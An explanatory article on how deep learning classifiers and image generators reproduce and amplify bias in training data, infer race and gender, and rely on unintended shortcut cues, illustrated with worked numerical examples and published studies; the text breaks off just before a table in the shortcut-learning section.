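# How deep learning models reproduce bias in their training data and infer race and gender unasked

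## What a trained classifier learns, and what "bias" means

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, photographs by the objects in them, or chest X-rays by whether they show signs of pneumonia. Deep learning, the usual way to build classifiers for images and text, uses a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose settings come from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes. The examples reflect the habits of the society that produced them and contain clues to people's race and gender, so a network can repeat social patterns or infer these traits without being instructed to do either.

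### From labelled images to a decision

Suppose a hospital wants software that detects pneumonia. Engineers collect 100,000 old chest X-rays, each labelled by a radiologist as 1 for pneumonia or 0 for no pneumonia. These labelled examples are the training data, and learning from them is called supervised learning. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described it as the most common form of machine learning.

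The network takes in the pixel values of an X-ray and returns a score between 0 and 1. Its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start random, so the first scores are meaningless. A formula called the loss measures how far each score is from the label. With two categories, the loss is often −ln(score) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − score) when the label is 0. If an X-ray labeled 1 for pneumonia scores 0.30, the loss is 1.20; if it scores 0.90, the loss is 0.11.

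Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. For every weight, the algorithm works out how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew by a tiny amount, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

The software does this for a few images, moves on to the next few, and stops when the average loss no longer falls. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a typical system might have hundreds of millions of weights. Engineers then check the result on a test set of images that were not used in training.

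No one specifies in this procedure what the model should look for. A feature is any property of the input that a model computes and can base its output on. Engineers designed the features of older systems by hand, but a deep learning model learns its features during training. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The loss depends on the score and the label, not on how the network arrived at the score. The network can lower the loss by using a cloudy patch in the lung, which is correlated with the label, but also by using a mark that one ward's scanner leaves on every film, if that ward happens to send more pneumonia patients. Such a mark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data although the designers did not mean the model to use it.

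The arithmetic runs in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In networks for images, according to LeCun and colleagues, the first layer typically responds to edges, the next to small arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects and whole objects. The list that comes out near the end, often several hundred or a few thousand numbers long, is the embedding of the image. The last step computes the score by multiplying each number in the embedding by a weight, adding up the products, adding a constant, and squeezing the total into the range from 0 to 1.

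Because the last step is so simple, engineers can easily replace it. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe networks that learn embeddings from unlabelled images, and a linear classifier that is then trained to sort the images using those embeddings. They concede that learning embeddings this way may extract a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the final task, so an embedding can hold far more information than any one classifier needs.

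To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to set a decision threshold, the score above which the system outputs a yes. *Evaluating a classifier*, a course page from the Swiss technical university EPFL, explains that this threshold is a choice. It depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the hospital tests its classifier on 1,000 new X-rays, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia, using a threshold of 0.5. The counts below are invented.

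| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.5 (flagged) | 80 | 90 |
| Score below 0.5 (not flagged) | 20 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the system catches, here 80 of the 100 ill patients, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system flags as positive, here 90 of the 900 healthy patients, or 10%. This rate is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false, which is 90 of the 170 flagged patients, or 53%.

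Both rates depend on the threshold, so an error rate describes a model only at a particular threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains that raising the threshold generally reduces both false positives and true positives. At 0.8, the same classifier might catch 60 ill patients and wrongly flag 27 healthy ones, for a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 3%.

To judge the scores themselves, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. Google's *Classification* explains that the area under it is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. The test set has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. If the ill patient has the higher score in 81,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect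 ranking gives 1. Error rates can still differ between groups when the AUROC is good in every group. If one group's scores all run a little higher, the ranking within that group stays the same, but a shared threshold will flag more of its healthy members.

### Senses of "bias"

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) calls "bias" an overloaded word. Much confusion about biased AI comes from switching between its meanings.

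Bias can mean a skewed sample, one that does not represent the people to whom the model will be applied. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a bank, which learns whether somebody repays a loan only if it grants one. Its records leave out everyone it turned away, so a model trained on those records has no direct information about them.

Statisticians also use "bias" to mean systematic error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, contrasts it with random error, which balances out on average. Collecting more data does not remove systematic error. For instance, courts and police often measure crime by arrests. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the data will consistently overstate that group's offending.

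In public debate, "biased" usually means that a system treats some groups unfairly. *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) counts discriminatory and unjust outcomes as bias, as well as inaccurate ones. A system can be unfair in this sense even when its data are accurate. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) gives the example of redlining, a discriminatory housing practice. People live in different housing because of past discrimination, and a perfectly accurate record of where they live preserves that result. Such a record has no statistical error to correct, so the objection is to the conditions it describes.

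*Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) surveyed the literature and concluded that bias in the steps leading to a model may or may not produce a biased model, and that its influence is sometimes good. An engineer who deliberately collects extra X-rays from a small group skews the sample, perhaps to that group's benefit. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that different types of bias can leave very similar effects in a dataset, so one can't always identify the cause from the data.

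Some technical uses of "bias" have no moral content. The constant in the last step of a network is called a "bias". *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) explains that "inductive bias" refers to the built-in assumptions that lead a model to prefer some solutions over others, and no model could learn without them. The international standard ISO/IEC TR 24027, which *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) adopts, defines bias as any systematic difference in treatment, wanted or unwanted.

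Even a simple comparison of errors between groups depends on which errors are counted. The standard example is COMPAS, a score that many US courts use to predict reoffending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, COMPAS does not take race as an input, yet the news site ProPublica reported in 2016 that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Its defenders replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both findings can be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

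Suppose the X-ray classifier has the same sensitivity (80%) and the same false positive rate (10%) in two groups of 1,000 patients. In a group with 100 ill patients, it raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alarms are correct. In a group with 300 ill patients, it raises 240 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so 77% are correct. When a condition is more common in one group than in the other, a classifier can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable alarms, except in unusual circumstances, such as when it is perfect. Counting errors can reveal a gap between groups, but calling that gap unfair also requires an argument about which gap matters.

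### Encoding, using and erring unequally

Claims that a network "knows" race or "is" sexist tend to mix three separate questions: whether it encodes an attribute such as race or gender, whether it uses that attribute, and whether its errors affect some groups more than others.

A model encodes an attribute if a probe, which is a small classifier, can predict that attribute from the model's embeddings. Researchers freeze the trained network's weights, run images through it, and train the probe on the resulting embeddings with, say, sex as the label. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) uses f for the original model, which maps an input x to a prediction ŷ and produces an intermediate list of numbers f<sub>l</sub>(x). The probe g maps f<sub>l</sub>(x) to another property z. *FairSplit* (2026) is typical of current practice with images. It fits a linear probe and a small two-layer network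 to the embeddings and reports accuracy on new images, averaged so that each category counts equally and guessing scores 50%.

A powerful probe can memorise its training examples, so Belinkov describes a control in which researchers shuffle the labels at random and measure how well the probe still does. Even a network with random weights passes on enough of its input for a probe to read a fair amount, so a successful probe does not by itself show that training put the attribute there. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the attribute is absent, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the probe may have been too simple to extract what the embedding holds.

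A model uses an attribute if changing the information about that attribute, and nothing else, would change the model's output. A probe cannot establish this because it never interacts with the original classifier. How errors compare across groups is a separate question, and answering it requires only the decisions, the true answers and each person's group.

Invented X-ray classifiers can show how far the three come apart.

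A model can encode a patient's sex without using it. Suppose only one number in the embedding tracks sex, the last step gives that number a weight of zero, and the error rates for men and women are the same. A probe can easily read sex from the embedding, but changing that number doesn't change any score.

*Use alone.* In this case, the image embedding contains no information about sex, but it does contain two signs of pneumonia that are equally reliable in all patients. The hospital's system also feeds the patient's recorded sex into the last step, which relies on one sign for women and the other for men. Changing the recorded sex changes the result for some patients, so the model uses sex. A probe on the embeddings still can't detect sex, and the error rates are the same for women and men.

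A classifier's error rates can differ between groups even when it doesn't encode or use group membership. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 patients have images that look alike, so the classifier can't tell the groups apart. The first group has 100 ill patients, 20 of whom have a form of the disease that doesn't show on the image. The second has 160 ill patients, and the disease doesn't show in 80 of them. The classifier flags 80 patients in each group, all correctly, so its sensitivity is 80% in the first group and 50% in the second.

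Real systems are rarely this simple. When the image is the only input, whatever the model uses must pass through the embedding, even if a weak probe misses it. But experiments also show that a model can encode information without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained language models on data in which some property of the sentences never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the embeddings. The researchers suspected that it came from the ready-made word embeddings the models started with.

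US discrimination law makes a roughly similar distinction. Schwartz and colleagues describe disparate treatment as a less favourable decision made because of a protected trait, such as race or sex, and disparate impact as a seemingly neutral rule disadvantaging one group more than others. Unequal errors are better evidence of a system's impact than of the reasons for its decisions.

### What race and gender labels record

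Both a probe and a comparison of error rates require a group label for each person. These labels come from people's own reports, official records, or someone else's guess, not from biological measurements.

Guessed labels are especially common for photographs. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) used paid online workers to rate people in COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. The workers rated skin on a six-step scale from lightest to darkest and gender expression as one of two options. Each person pictured received three ratings, none of them their own. *REVISE* (2020) labels the same collection even more indirectly, counting an image as male if at least one caption contains the word "man" and none contains "woman".

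Sometimes software guesses the labels. In *Gender Privacy* (2018), a commercial program assigned a race to each photograph, a majority vote decided the label for people with several photographs, and the researchers then corrected obvious mistakes by eye. The labels in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) also come from a face classifier, with a human annotator who could overrule it or enter "Unsure". When the annotator leaves one of the classifier's mistakes uncorrected, researchers end up judging another network against that mistake.

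The categories vary as well. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) uses two widely used face datasets. UTKFace has four race groups (White, Black, Indian, Asian), while FairFace has seven, including Latino and Middle Eastern. In UTKFace, Latino and Middle Eastern people would have to be placed in another category. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found that the documentation of face datasets rarely explains how the makers chose their categories, which makes the labels seem more objective than they are. Gender labels are mostly binary. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a very large web dataset, stresses that a picture can show only perceived gender.

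If a probe predicts annotators' "race" labels with 95% accuracy, the embedding can be used to predict how annotators sort faces. This is the right thing to know for some purposes, since much discrimination depends on how people look to others. A result based on patients' self-reported race is a different finding, because the race a person reports can differ from the one an annotator assigns them.

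## How skewed training data makes a skewed classifier

A network can copy a social pattern only if its training data contains that pattern, but nobody has to put it there on purpose. People choose which photographs to take and post, researchers gather them, and annotators label them. At each step, some groups can become scarcer than others or appear alongside different objects or people. Training reproduces this skew, and turning the network's scores into decisions can increase it.

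### Four ways skew gets into data

The most obvious problem is a shortage of examples. Training lowers the average loss over all the data, so if a group supplies only 2% of the images, a feature that fails for that group hardly raises the average. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same gender classifier on UTKFace, on FairFace and on BalancedFace, a new collection more evenly balanced across combinations of age, race and gender. The UTKFace classifier recognised 83.0% of white women as women, but only 55.0% of Black women. The figures were 79.2% and 65.0% for the FairFace classifier, and 78.5% and 72.1% for the BalancedFace one.

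The results for Black men went the other way, with the UTKFace classifier recognising 92.5% of them as men and the BalancedFace classifier 73.5%. So the UTKFace classifier leaned towards calling Black faces male, rather than just being inaccurate on them. The researchers split each dataset into its own training and test images, so differences between the test images may account for part of the gap between the classifiers.

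Labels can also carry the judgements of the people who assign them. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) studied face recognition using datasets that included CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of over 10,000 celebrities, each with 40 yes/no labels. One label is "attractive", and no measurement could show that an annotator got it wrong. If the annotators favoured younger faces or lighter skin, a network that reproduces those preferences will have a lower loss than one that does not. Other labels sound more factual but still depend on impressions. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found that CelebA's "young" label is associated with women and its "big nose" label with men.

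A third kind of skew arises when a group appears more often with certain objects, activities or words. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that women do the cooking in 67% of the cooking pictures in imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* searched the captions of about 375 million web images for 63 words related to crime. Among the images whose captions contained any of these words, the share showing men was 57% higher than in the whole dataset. The share was 51% higher for people perceived as Black, 206% higher for people perceived as Middle Eastern and 22% lower for people perceived as white. The race labels came from a classifier that agreed only moderately with human annotators, though almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

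Recording conditions are the least visible way for skew to enter training data. Photographers may frame men and women differently, and one ward's scanner may leave its own mark on every X-ray. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) reduced every photograph in COCO to its average red, green and blue values. A simple classifier given only these three numbers could tell images labelled male from images labelled female slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58. In OpenImages, another large photograph collection, it reached 0.59. This is probably because many of the men stand on grassy sports fields, while many of the women, generally with lighter skin, appear in close-up.

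### Reading gender from the surroundings

Meister and colleagues also removed parts of the COCO pictures and retrained a network on what was left. With the whole picture, the network predicted the gender label with an AUROC of 0.93. It still reached 0.71 when they covered the person with a rectangle and left only the background, and 0.75 when they left only a white silhouette on black. Even with just the positions of the joints, scaled to the same size and centred, a small network reached 0.58. The poses it scored as most male were smaller and in action, and the ones it scored as most female were larger and standing still.

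Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, asked whether the same cues are present in the image collections that researchers use to test models for gender bias. They took four of these benchmarks and sampled equal numbers of images of women and men, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. From each image they then extracted one kind of information. For colour they shrank the image to 8 × 8 pixels, and for lighting they kept only average brightness values in a similar grid. For objects they kept just a list of the things an object detector found, and for background they blacked out the person. A separate classifier tried to predict gender from each, with these accuracies:

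| Benchmark | Objects | Background | Colour | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 76.3% | 60.9% | 56.3% | 51.0% |
| FACET | 70.6% | 62.1% | 57.0% | 49.9% |
| MIAP | 73.3% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 51.7% |
| PHASE | 81.3% | 66.3% | 68.0% | 60.1% |

A bare list of objects therefore identifies the gender label about three times in four. Lighting is close to useless except in PHASE.

These cues affect what a bias test measures. Hirota and colleagues gave several vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, questions such as whether the person in the picture could become a teacher. They measured bias as the gap between the share of "yes" answers for men and the share for women. They then altered the pictures slightly, without changing how people perceived the person's gender. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the measured bias of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20.1% on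 average. Weakly blurring the background changed the model's measured bias on COCO-gender by 166%. These are relative changes, so a small original gap can produce a large percentage, although the researchers excluded gaps close to zero.

Some researchers conclude that gender-bias benchmarks for image models partly measure responses to objects and backgrounds, not to gender itself. The distinction matters to anyone trying to find out which features a model uses, but less to a woman who gets a worse answer because her photograph shows a kitchen. If women's photographs show kitchens more often, a model that responds only to kitchens will still treat women and men differently on average.

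### Why training copies label frequencies

The logarithmic loss from the pneumonia example is called cross-entropy. Minimising it pushes the score towards the frequency of the label among similar examples. This follows from a few lines of algebra.

Suppose that a set of images gives the network exactly the same information, so that it must give them all the same score s. A share p of these images has the label 1. The average loss over the set is

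L(s) = −p ln(s) − (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

and its slope is

−p/s + (1 − p)/(1 − s).

The slope is zero when s = p, and the loss falls as the score approaches p from either side. Gradient descent therefore moves the score towards p.

Suppose a classifier is trained on pictures of cooks whose faces and bodies are out of view, and 67% of the pictures are labeled "woman". If it gives every picture a score of 0.67 for "woman", its average cross-entropy loss is 0.634. A score of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.693, and a score of 0.9 would give 0.830. The loss is lowest when the score equals the share of training pictures labeled "woman", whether that share reflects who cooks, who gets photographed cooking, or how the annotators guessed.

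Ideally, the network's score for a label matches how often that label appears among training images that look alike to the network, rather than in the dataset as a whole. If a picture plainly shows a man cooking, nearly all similar training images have the label "man", so the score for "woman" should be close to zero. The skew matters most when the picture leaves the person's gender unclear. Networks with limited data or limited size only approximate these frequencies, and many are overconfident.

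### How a decision turns copying into amplification

A network that exactly reproduced the frequencies in its training data could still make more skewed decisions than that data. Suppose 67 of 100 cooking images show women. The person's gender is clear in 70 of the images, the other 30 contain no cue, and women make up 67% of each group. The model labels the clear images correctly and gives each of the others a 0.67 score for "woman". With a threshold of 0.5, it labels all 30 of those images "woman", which brings the total to about 77 of 100.

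| | Women | Men | Labelled "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 46.9 | 23.1 | 46.9 |
| Unclear images | 20.1 | 9.9 | 30 |
| All images | 67 | 33 | 76.9 |

The training data were 67% women, but the model's output is 76.9% women. This is bias amplification, a stronger link between a group and a label in the model's outputs than in its training data. The scores still average 0.67 over the 100 images. The extra share of about ten percentage points comes from the threshold, which turns a moderate probability into a yes. The model mislabels 30% of the men and none of the women.

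The model could avoid this by randomly labeling each unclear image "woman" with a probability of 67%. Its output would then match the data on average, but it would make about 13.3 mistakes instead of 9.9. A developer who chooses between the two models by accuracy will pick the one that amplifies the bias.

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this for simple data in which each category's features follow bell curves and vary independently. Even the best possible classifier predicts the more common category more often than it occurs, and the excess grows as the features become less informative. If three quarters of the examples belong to one category and the averages of the two categories are half a standard deviation apart, the paper's formula implies that the best classifier will choose the more common category about 99% of the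 time, and any correction would make it less accurate.

Leino and colleagues found a form of bias amplification that developers can remove without losing accuracy. When training examples are scarce, gradient descent tends to give too much weight to weakly informative features. If more of these features point towards one category than the other, their combined effect biases predictions towards that category, even when both are equally common. The problem shrinks as the training data grow. In a network trained to predict CelebA's "attractive" label, removing selected features eliminated 95% of the bias, measured as the excess of a label's predicted frequency over its true frequency.

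### Measuring amplification in trained networks

Zhao and colleagues made the first measurement of this kind for models that predict several linked labels at once. Their imSitu model predicted both the activity in a picture and the person doing it. For each activity, they calculated a bias score:

bias towards women = images with women ÷ (images with women + images with men)

They compared this score in the training data with the score in the model's predictions for new images. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training data but 16% in the predictions. By the reasoning in the worked example, women's share would rise from 67% to 84% if about half of the pictures gave no cue. Men's share of "serving" also fell, from 40% to 12%, while their share of "tuning" rose from 88% to 100%.

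The skew grew by an average of 0.050, or five percentage points, across 212 activities. A second model, which predicted 66 kinds of object in COCO along with the person's gender, increased the skew by an average of 0.036. Fewer than half of the activities showed amplification, and strongly skewed activities and objects tended to show more of it.

Wang and Russakovsky re-examined the COCO result and found several problems with the measure of bias. The measure counts an object as linked to men if men appear in more than half of its pictures. But COCO contains about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men appear in most pictures of almost any object. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, well below their share of the whole dataset, so ovens are linked to women. The model strengthened that link, yet the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

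The measure also mixes two errors. A model may predict an object because of the person's gender, or predict the person's gender because of the object. Zhao and colleagues had reported that men's share of keyboard images rose from 70% to 83% in the model's predictions. The model detected keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, in 0.20% of them when the true figure was 0.32%. But when a keyboard was present, it labelled the person a man 78% of the time, although the true share was 70%. The problem was in the gender prediction, so changing the object detector would have been the wrong fix.

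Wang and Russakovsky proposed measuring the two directions separately. For the effect of gender on an object label, they compare how often the model predicts the object for a gender with how often the object is really there:

change = P(object predicted | gender) − P(object present | gender)

"Directional Bias Amplification" compares how often a model predicts an object for people of a given gender with how often the object actually appears with them. A difference counts as amplification if it strengthens the link in the data and as a reduction if it weakens it. For the other direction, gender and object swap roles. When the researchers covered the people in COCO pictures, the original measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, which suggested that amplification grew. The separate measures showed that gender had less influence on the object predictions, as one would expect. The increase came from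 the gender predictions, which had to rely on objects once the people were hidden.

The COCO model predicted "man" in 75.6% of the test pictures, although men appeared in only 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold so that the model predicted men about as often as they appeared, Zhao and colleagues' measure of amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Most of the average effect in this experiment therefore came from the threshold used to turn scores into decisions, much as in the worked example.

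That does not rule out amplification in general. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, found it in models that never predict gender and were trained on balanced data. They tested how accurately a second network could predict a person's gender from the object labels alone. With the correct labels for COCO, its accuracy was 67.7%. Because a trained model makes mistakes, they added random errors to the correct labels until these were only as accurate as the model's, and the second network's accuracy fell to 60.5%. With the model's actual outputs, it was 70.5%. They used the difference between the last two figures, 9.9 points, as their measure of amplification.

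The researchers then discarded images until nearly every object appeared equally often with women and men. The correct labels now contained almost no information about gender, but the model's outputs still contained some, and amplification was 10.4 points. In imSitu, amplification was 20.5 points before balancing and 21.6 after. The researchers attribute this to features that nobody had labelled and so nobody could balance. For example, a dataset might show equal numbers of women and men cooking, but children might often be in those images and appear more often with women. A model can learn to associate children with cooking, and will then predict cooking more often for women.

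These figures call for some caution because balancing COCO left only 6,156 of the 22,826 training images, which made the model much less accurate. The second network also received yes/no labels from the dataset but finely graded scores from the model. Graded scores can carry more information, so some of the difference may come from the format. Still, the result exposes a gap in Wang and Russakovsky's later measure. *DPA* (2024) showed in simulations that their measure of gender's effect on a label stays at zero whenever the dataset is balanced, however skewed the predictions are, and proposed an alternative that detects the change. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends directional measurement to image captions.

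In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues tested when networks amplify bias by creating groups with no social meaning. They inverted the colours of some images, so that an inverted shirt belonged to one group and an ordinary shirt to the other, and varied how strongly inversion correlated with the label. The networks consistently amplified partial correlations. They did not create a correlation where there was none, and a perfect correlation left no room for amplification.

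The networks amplified bias mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the category. Very small networks amplified it strongly, probably because they could learn little beyond the easy cue. Networks above a certain size also amplified it more, and the researchers suspect that these used the group as extra evidence to become more confident. Gender is often easy to recognise in photographs, so the result may well carry over to photographs of people, but inverted colours are a much cleaner signal than anything in a real picture of a person.

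### Image generators since 2025

Much of the newer work concerns programs that produce pictures from a written prompt. Most are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. A similar argument applies to these models, though they are not classifiers. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) explains that training fits them to the distribution of the data, so one should expect them to reproduce the data's bias.

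*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* tested how closely gender bias in models follows gender skew in training data. For words such as "sailor", the researchers calculated women's share of the captioned images that showed only women or only men. They then had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion draw 100 pictures for each word. A straight line fitted to the results accounted for 63% to 64% of the variation in women's share of the generated pictures. For CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, the main tests gave 57% to 71%. The comparison is slightly indirect for Stable Diffusion, which was trained on data from a larger, related collection. The figures show that the bias follows the data, but not that it is the same size, because a straight line can also fit well when a model exaggerates every skew by the same factor. The results for race were inconclusive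 because too few captions linked the words to people who were not white.

Other studies compare generated pictures with employment statistics, so any skew they find may already be present in the training data. The findings vary by model and country. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that one generator, Gen-4, exaggerated the gender skew of occupations by 43.81% relative to US figures, while Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 reduced it. *BAFIS* (2026) found no increase in bias relative to German labour statistics.

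Some of the largest gaps reverse a real pattern instead of exaggerating it. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that women make up 82% of US social workers but only 22% of the social workers drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1. This suggests that the model has a general tendency to draw men.

How a model generates pictures can contribute to such a tendency. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) examined "guidance", a setting that makes a picture match its prompt more closely. It found that guidance in Stable Diffusion 3 strengthened the real-world majority in 75.0% of the cases where men were the majority and 70.8% of those where women were. This difference is small, but the effect was also larger on average for men. *How I Met Your Bias* found that changing the settings of the drawing process can reduce a model's bias without further training.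 Part of the skew therefore depends on choices made after training, as it does with a classifier's threshold.

### Is a skewed model merely accurate?

One objection is that a model that reflects the world is working as it should. If women do most of the cooking, the argument goes, a model that links women with cooking has learned a fact, and calling this bias faults the model for a pattern that exists in the world.

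The objection has some merit, because developers want a model to match the correct answer when there is one, such as whether a photograph contains a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky point out that a perfectly accurate model has no bias amplification, so accuracy and avoiding amplification do not conflict in principle. But Leino and colleagues' result means that forcing a classifier's outputs to match the true frequencies can reduce accuracy when the evidence is poor.

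A model reproduces patterns in its training data, which often misrepresent the world. The COCO image dataset, for example, shows 2.5 men for every woman. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) gave the same gender-neutral prompts to Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Google's system produced mostly images of women and OpenAI's mostly images of men, so at least one of them doesn't reflect the real proportions. A model that amplifies bias doesn't match even its own training data, as the cooking pictures show.

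Some tasks have no correct answer for a model to reproduce. CelebA's annotators could not be right or wrong about who is attractive, and many words can fill the blank in a sentence. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in pronouns for occupations and compared its choices with three baselines. The same choices gave a measured amplification of 0.137 relative to an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to English Wikipedia, and −0.125 relative to US employment figures. Whether the model exaggerates bias therefore depends on which baseline people decide it should match, and that decision is not a question of accuracy.

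A classifier that matches the bias in its training data without amplifying it can still have seriously different error rates across groups. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no bias amplification in the COMPAS reoffending scores at nearly any threshold, even though the scores' false positive rates differ by race.

Even if a developer accepts employment statistics as the right target for an image generator, matching women's share of the training pictures for each occupation to their share of its workforce is not enough to meet that target. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list this as an open problem and write that no current training method produces the desired result.

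## Why networks rely on cues nobody intended

A network trained on skewed data can learn to link kitchens with women, or a scanner mark with pneumonia. The skew does not explain why the network relies on these cues when the same picture also contains better evidence. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning".

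In one simple example, researchers trained a small network to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes. It had learned position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller. Testing on images with the same layout can't show which rule a network learned, since all of these rules give the right answers.

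Networks trained on ordinary photographs often fail to recognise a cow on a beach, because most of the cows in their training data stood on grass. One pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on those from other hospitals. It could identify the hospital almost perfectly from cues such as a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals.

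Overall accuracy can hide a model's reliance on an unintended cue. Suppose the background agrees with the label in 950 of 1,000 training images. A model that uses only the background gets those 950 right and the other 50 wrong, so it scores 95% overall and 0% on the exceptions. It will also score 95% on a test set with the same proportions. If the exceptions are mostly people from one group, the model fails that group almost completely.

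Using a shortcut can even be the best way to score well on data that resemble the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a type of regression, that there is a trade-off between avoiding such a cue and keeping the error low on these data. The drawback of using the cue becomes visible only when the link between cue and label changes, or when somebody counts the errors on the exceptions separately.

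### Why a programmer cannot list the cues

To list and block shortcuts beforehand, programmers would need a precise statement of the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people mostly cannot write one for complex problems. If anybody could define a cow in terms of pixel values, a network would not need to learn the definition from examples. Any unintended property of the pixels that correlates with the label is a possible shortcut. In COCO, even the average colour of the picture was enough to predict gender labels slightly better than chance.

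Some useful patterns are also too faint for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training image very slightly, until a trained network assigned it to a different category. The network might now classify a picture of a dog as a cat, though a person would still see the same dog. The researchers then labelled each altered image with its new category, so nearly the whole new dataset looked mislabelled to a person.

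"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify them. They relabelled each picture to match the network's mistake, so a dog that the network classified as a cat was labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. Accuracy was 63.3% when the new categories had been picked at random. It was still 43.7% when every category had a fixed substitute, so that whatever people could see in a picture pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

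The cues that networks use may not be completely invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people saw altered images and guessed which labels a computer would give them. They did well above chance on most of the images. But recognising a pattern when offered a choice of labels is much easier than thinking of it before training. Networks that predict race from heavily filtered X-rays may also rely on patterns that nobody would have thought to list beforehand.

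### Why the easy cue wins

A model with two features is enough to show how training comes to favour a shortcut over better evidence. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The intended feature is always right but small, with the value 0.2 × y. The shortcut has size 1 and is right in 90% of the images, so its value is y in those and −y in the rest. The model computes

score = w₁ × intended feature + w₂ × shortcut

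and predicts +1 if the score is positive. The loss for one image is ln(1 + e^(−y × score)), which is the cross-entropy from the pneumonia example written for labels of +1 and −1. Both weights start at zero.

For each image, gradient descent moves a weight in proportion to

y × feature × q,

where q = 1/(1 + e^(y × score)) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. At the start all scores are zero, so q is ½ for every image. The average pushes on the two weights are

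intended feature: ½ × 0.2 = 0.1

shortcut: ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4

With a step size of 1, these are also the weights after the first step, so the shortcut has four times the weight of the intended feature. Its influence on the score is twenty times as large, because a feature's size affects the weight it gets and the model then multiplies that weight by the feature again. The shortcut's influence is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and the intended feature's is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The model now gets every exception wrong, even though the intended feature was available from the start and is never wrong.

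Further training slowly reverses this. The table gives the size of each feature's contribution to the score.

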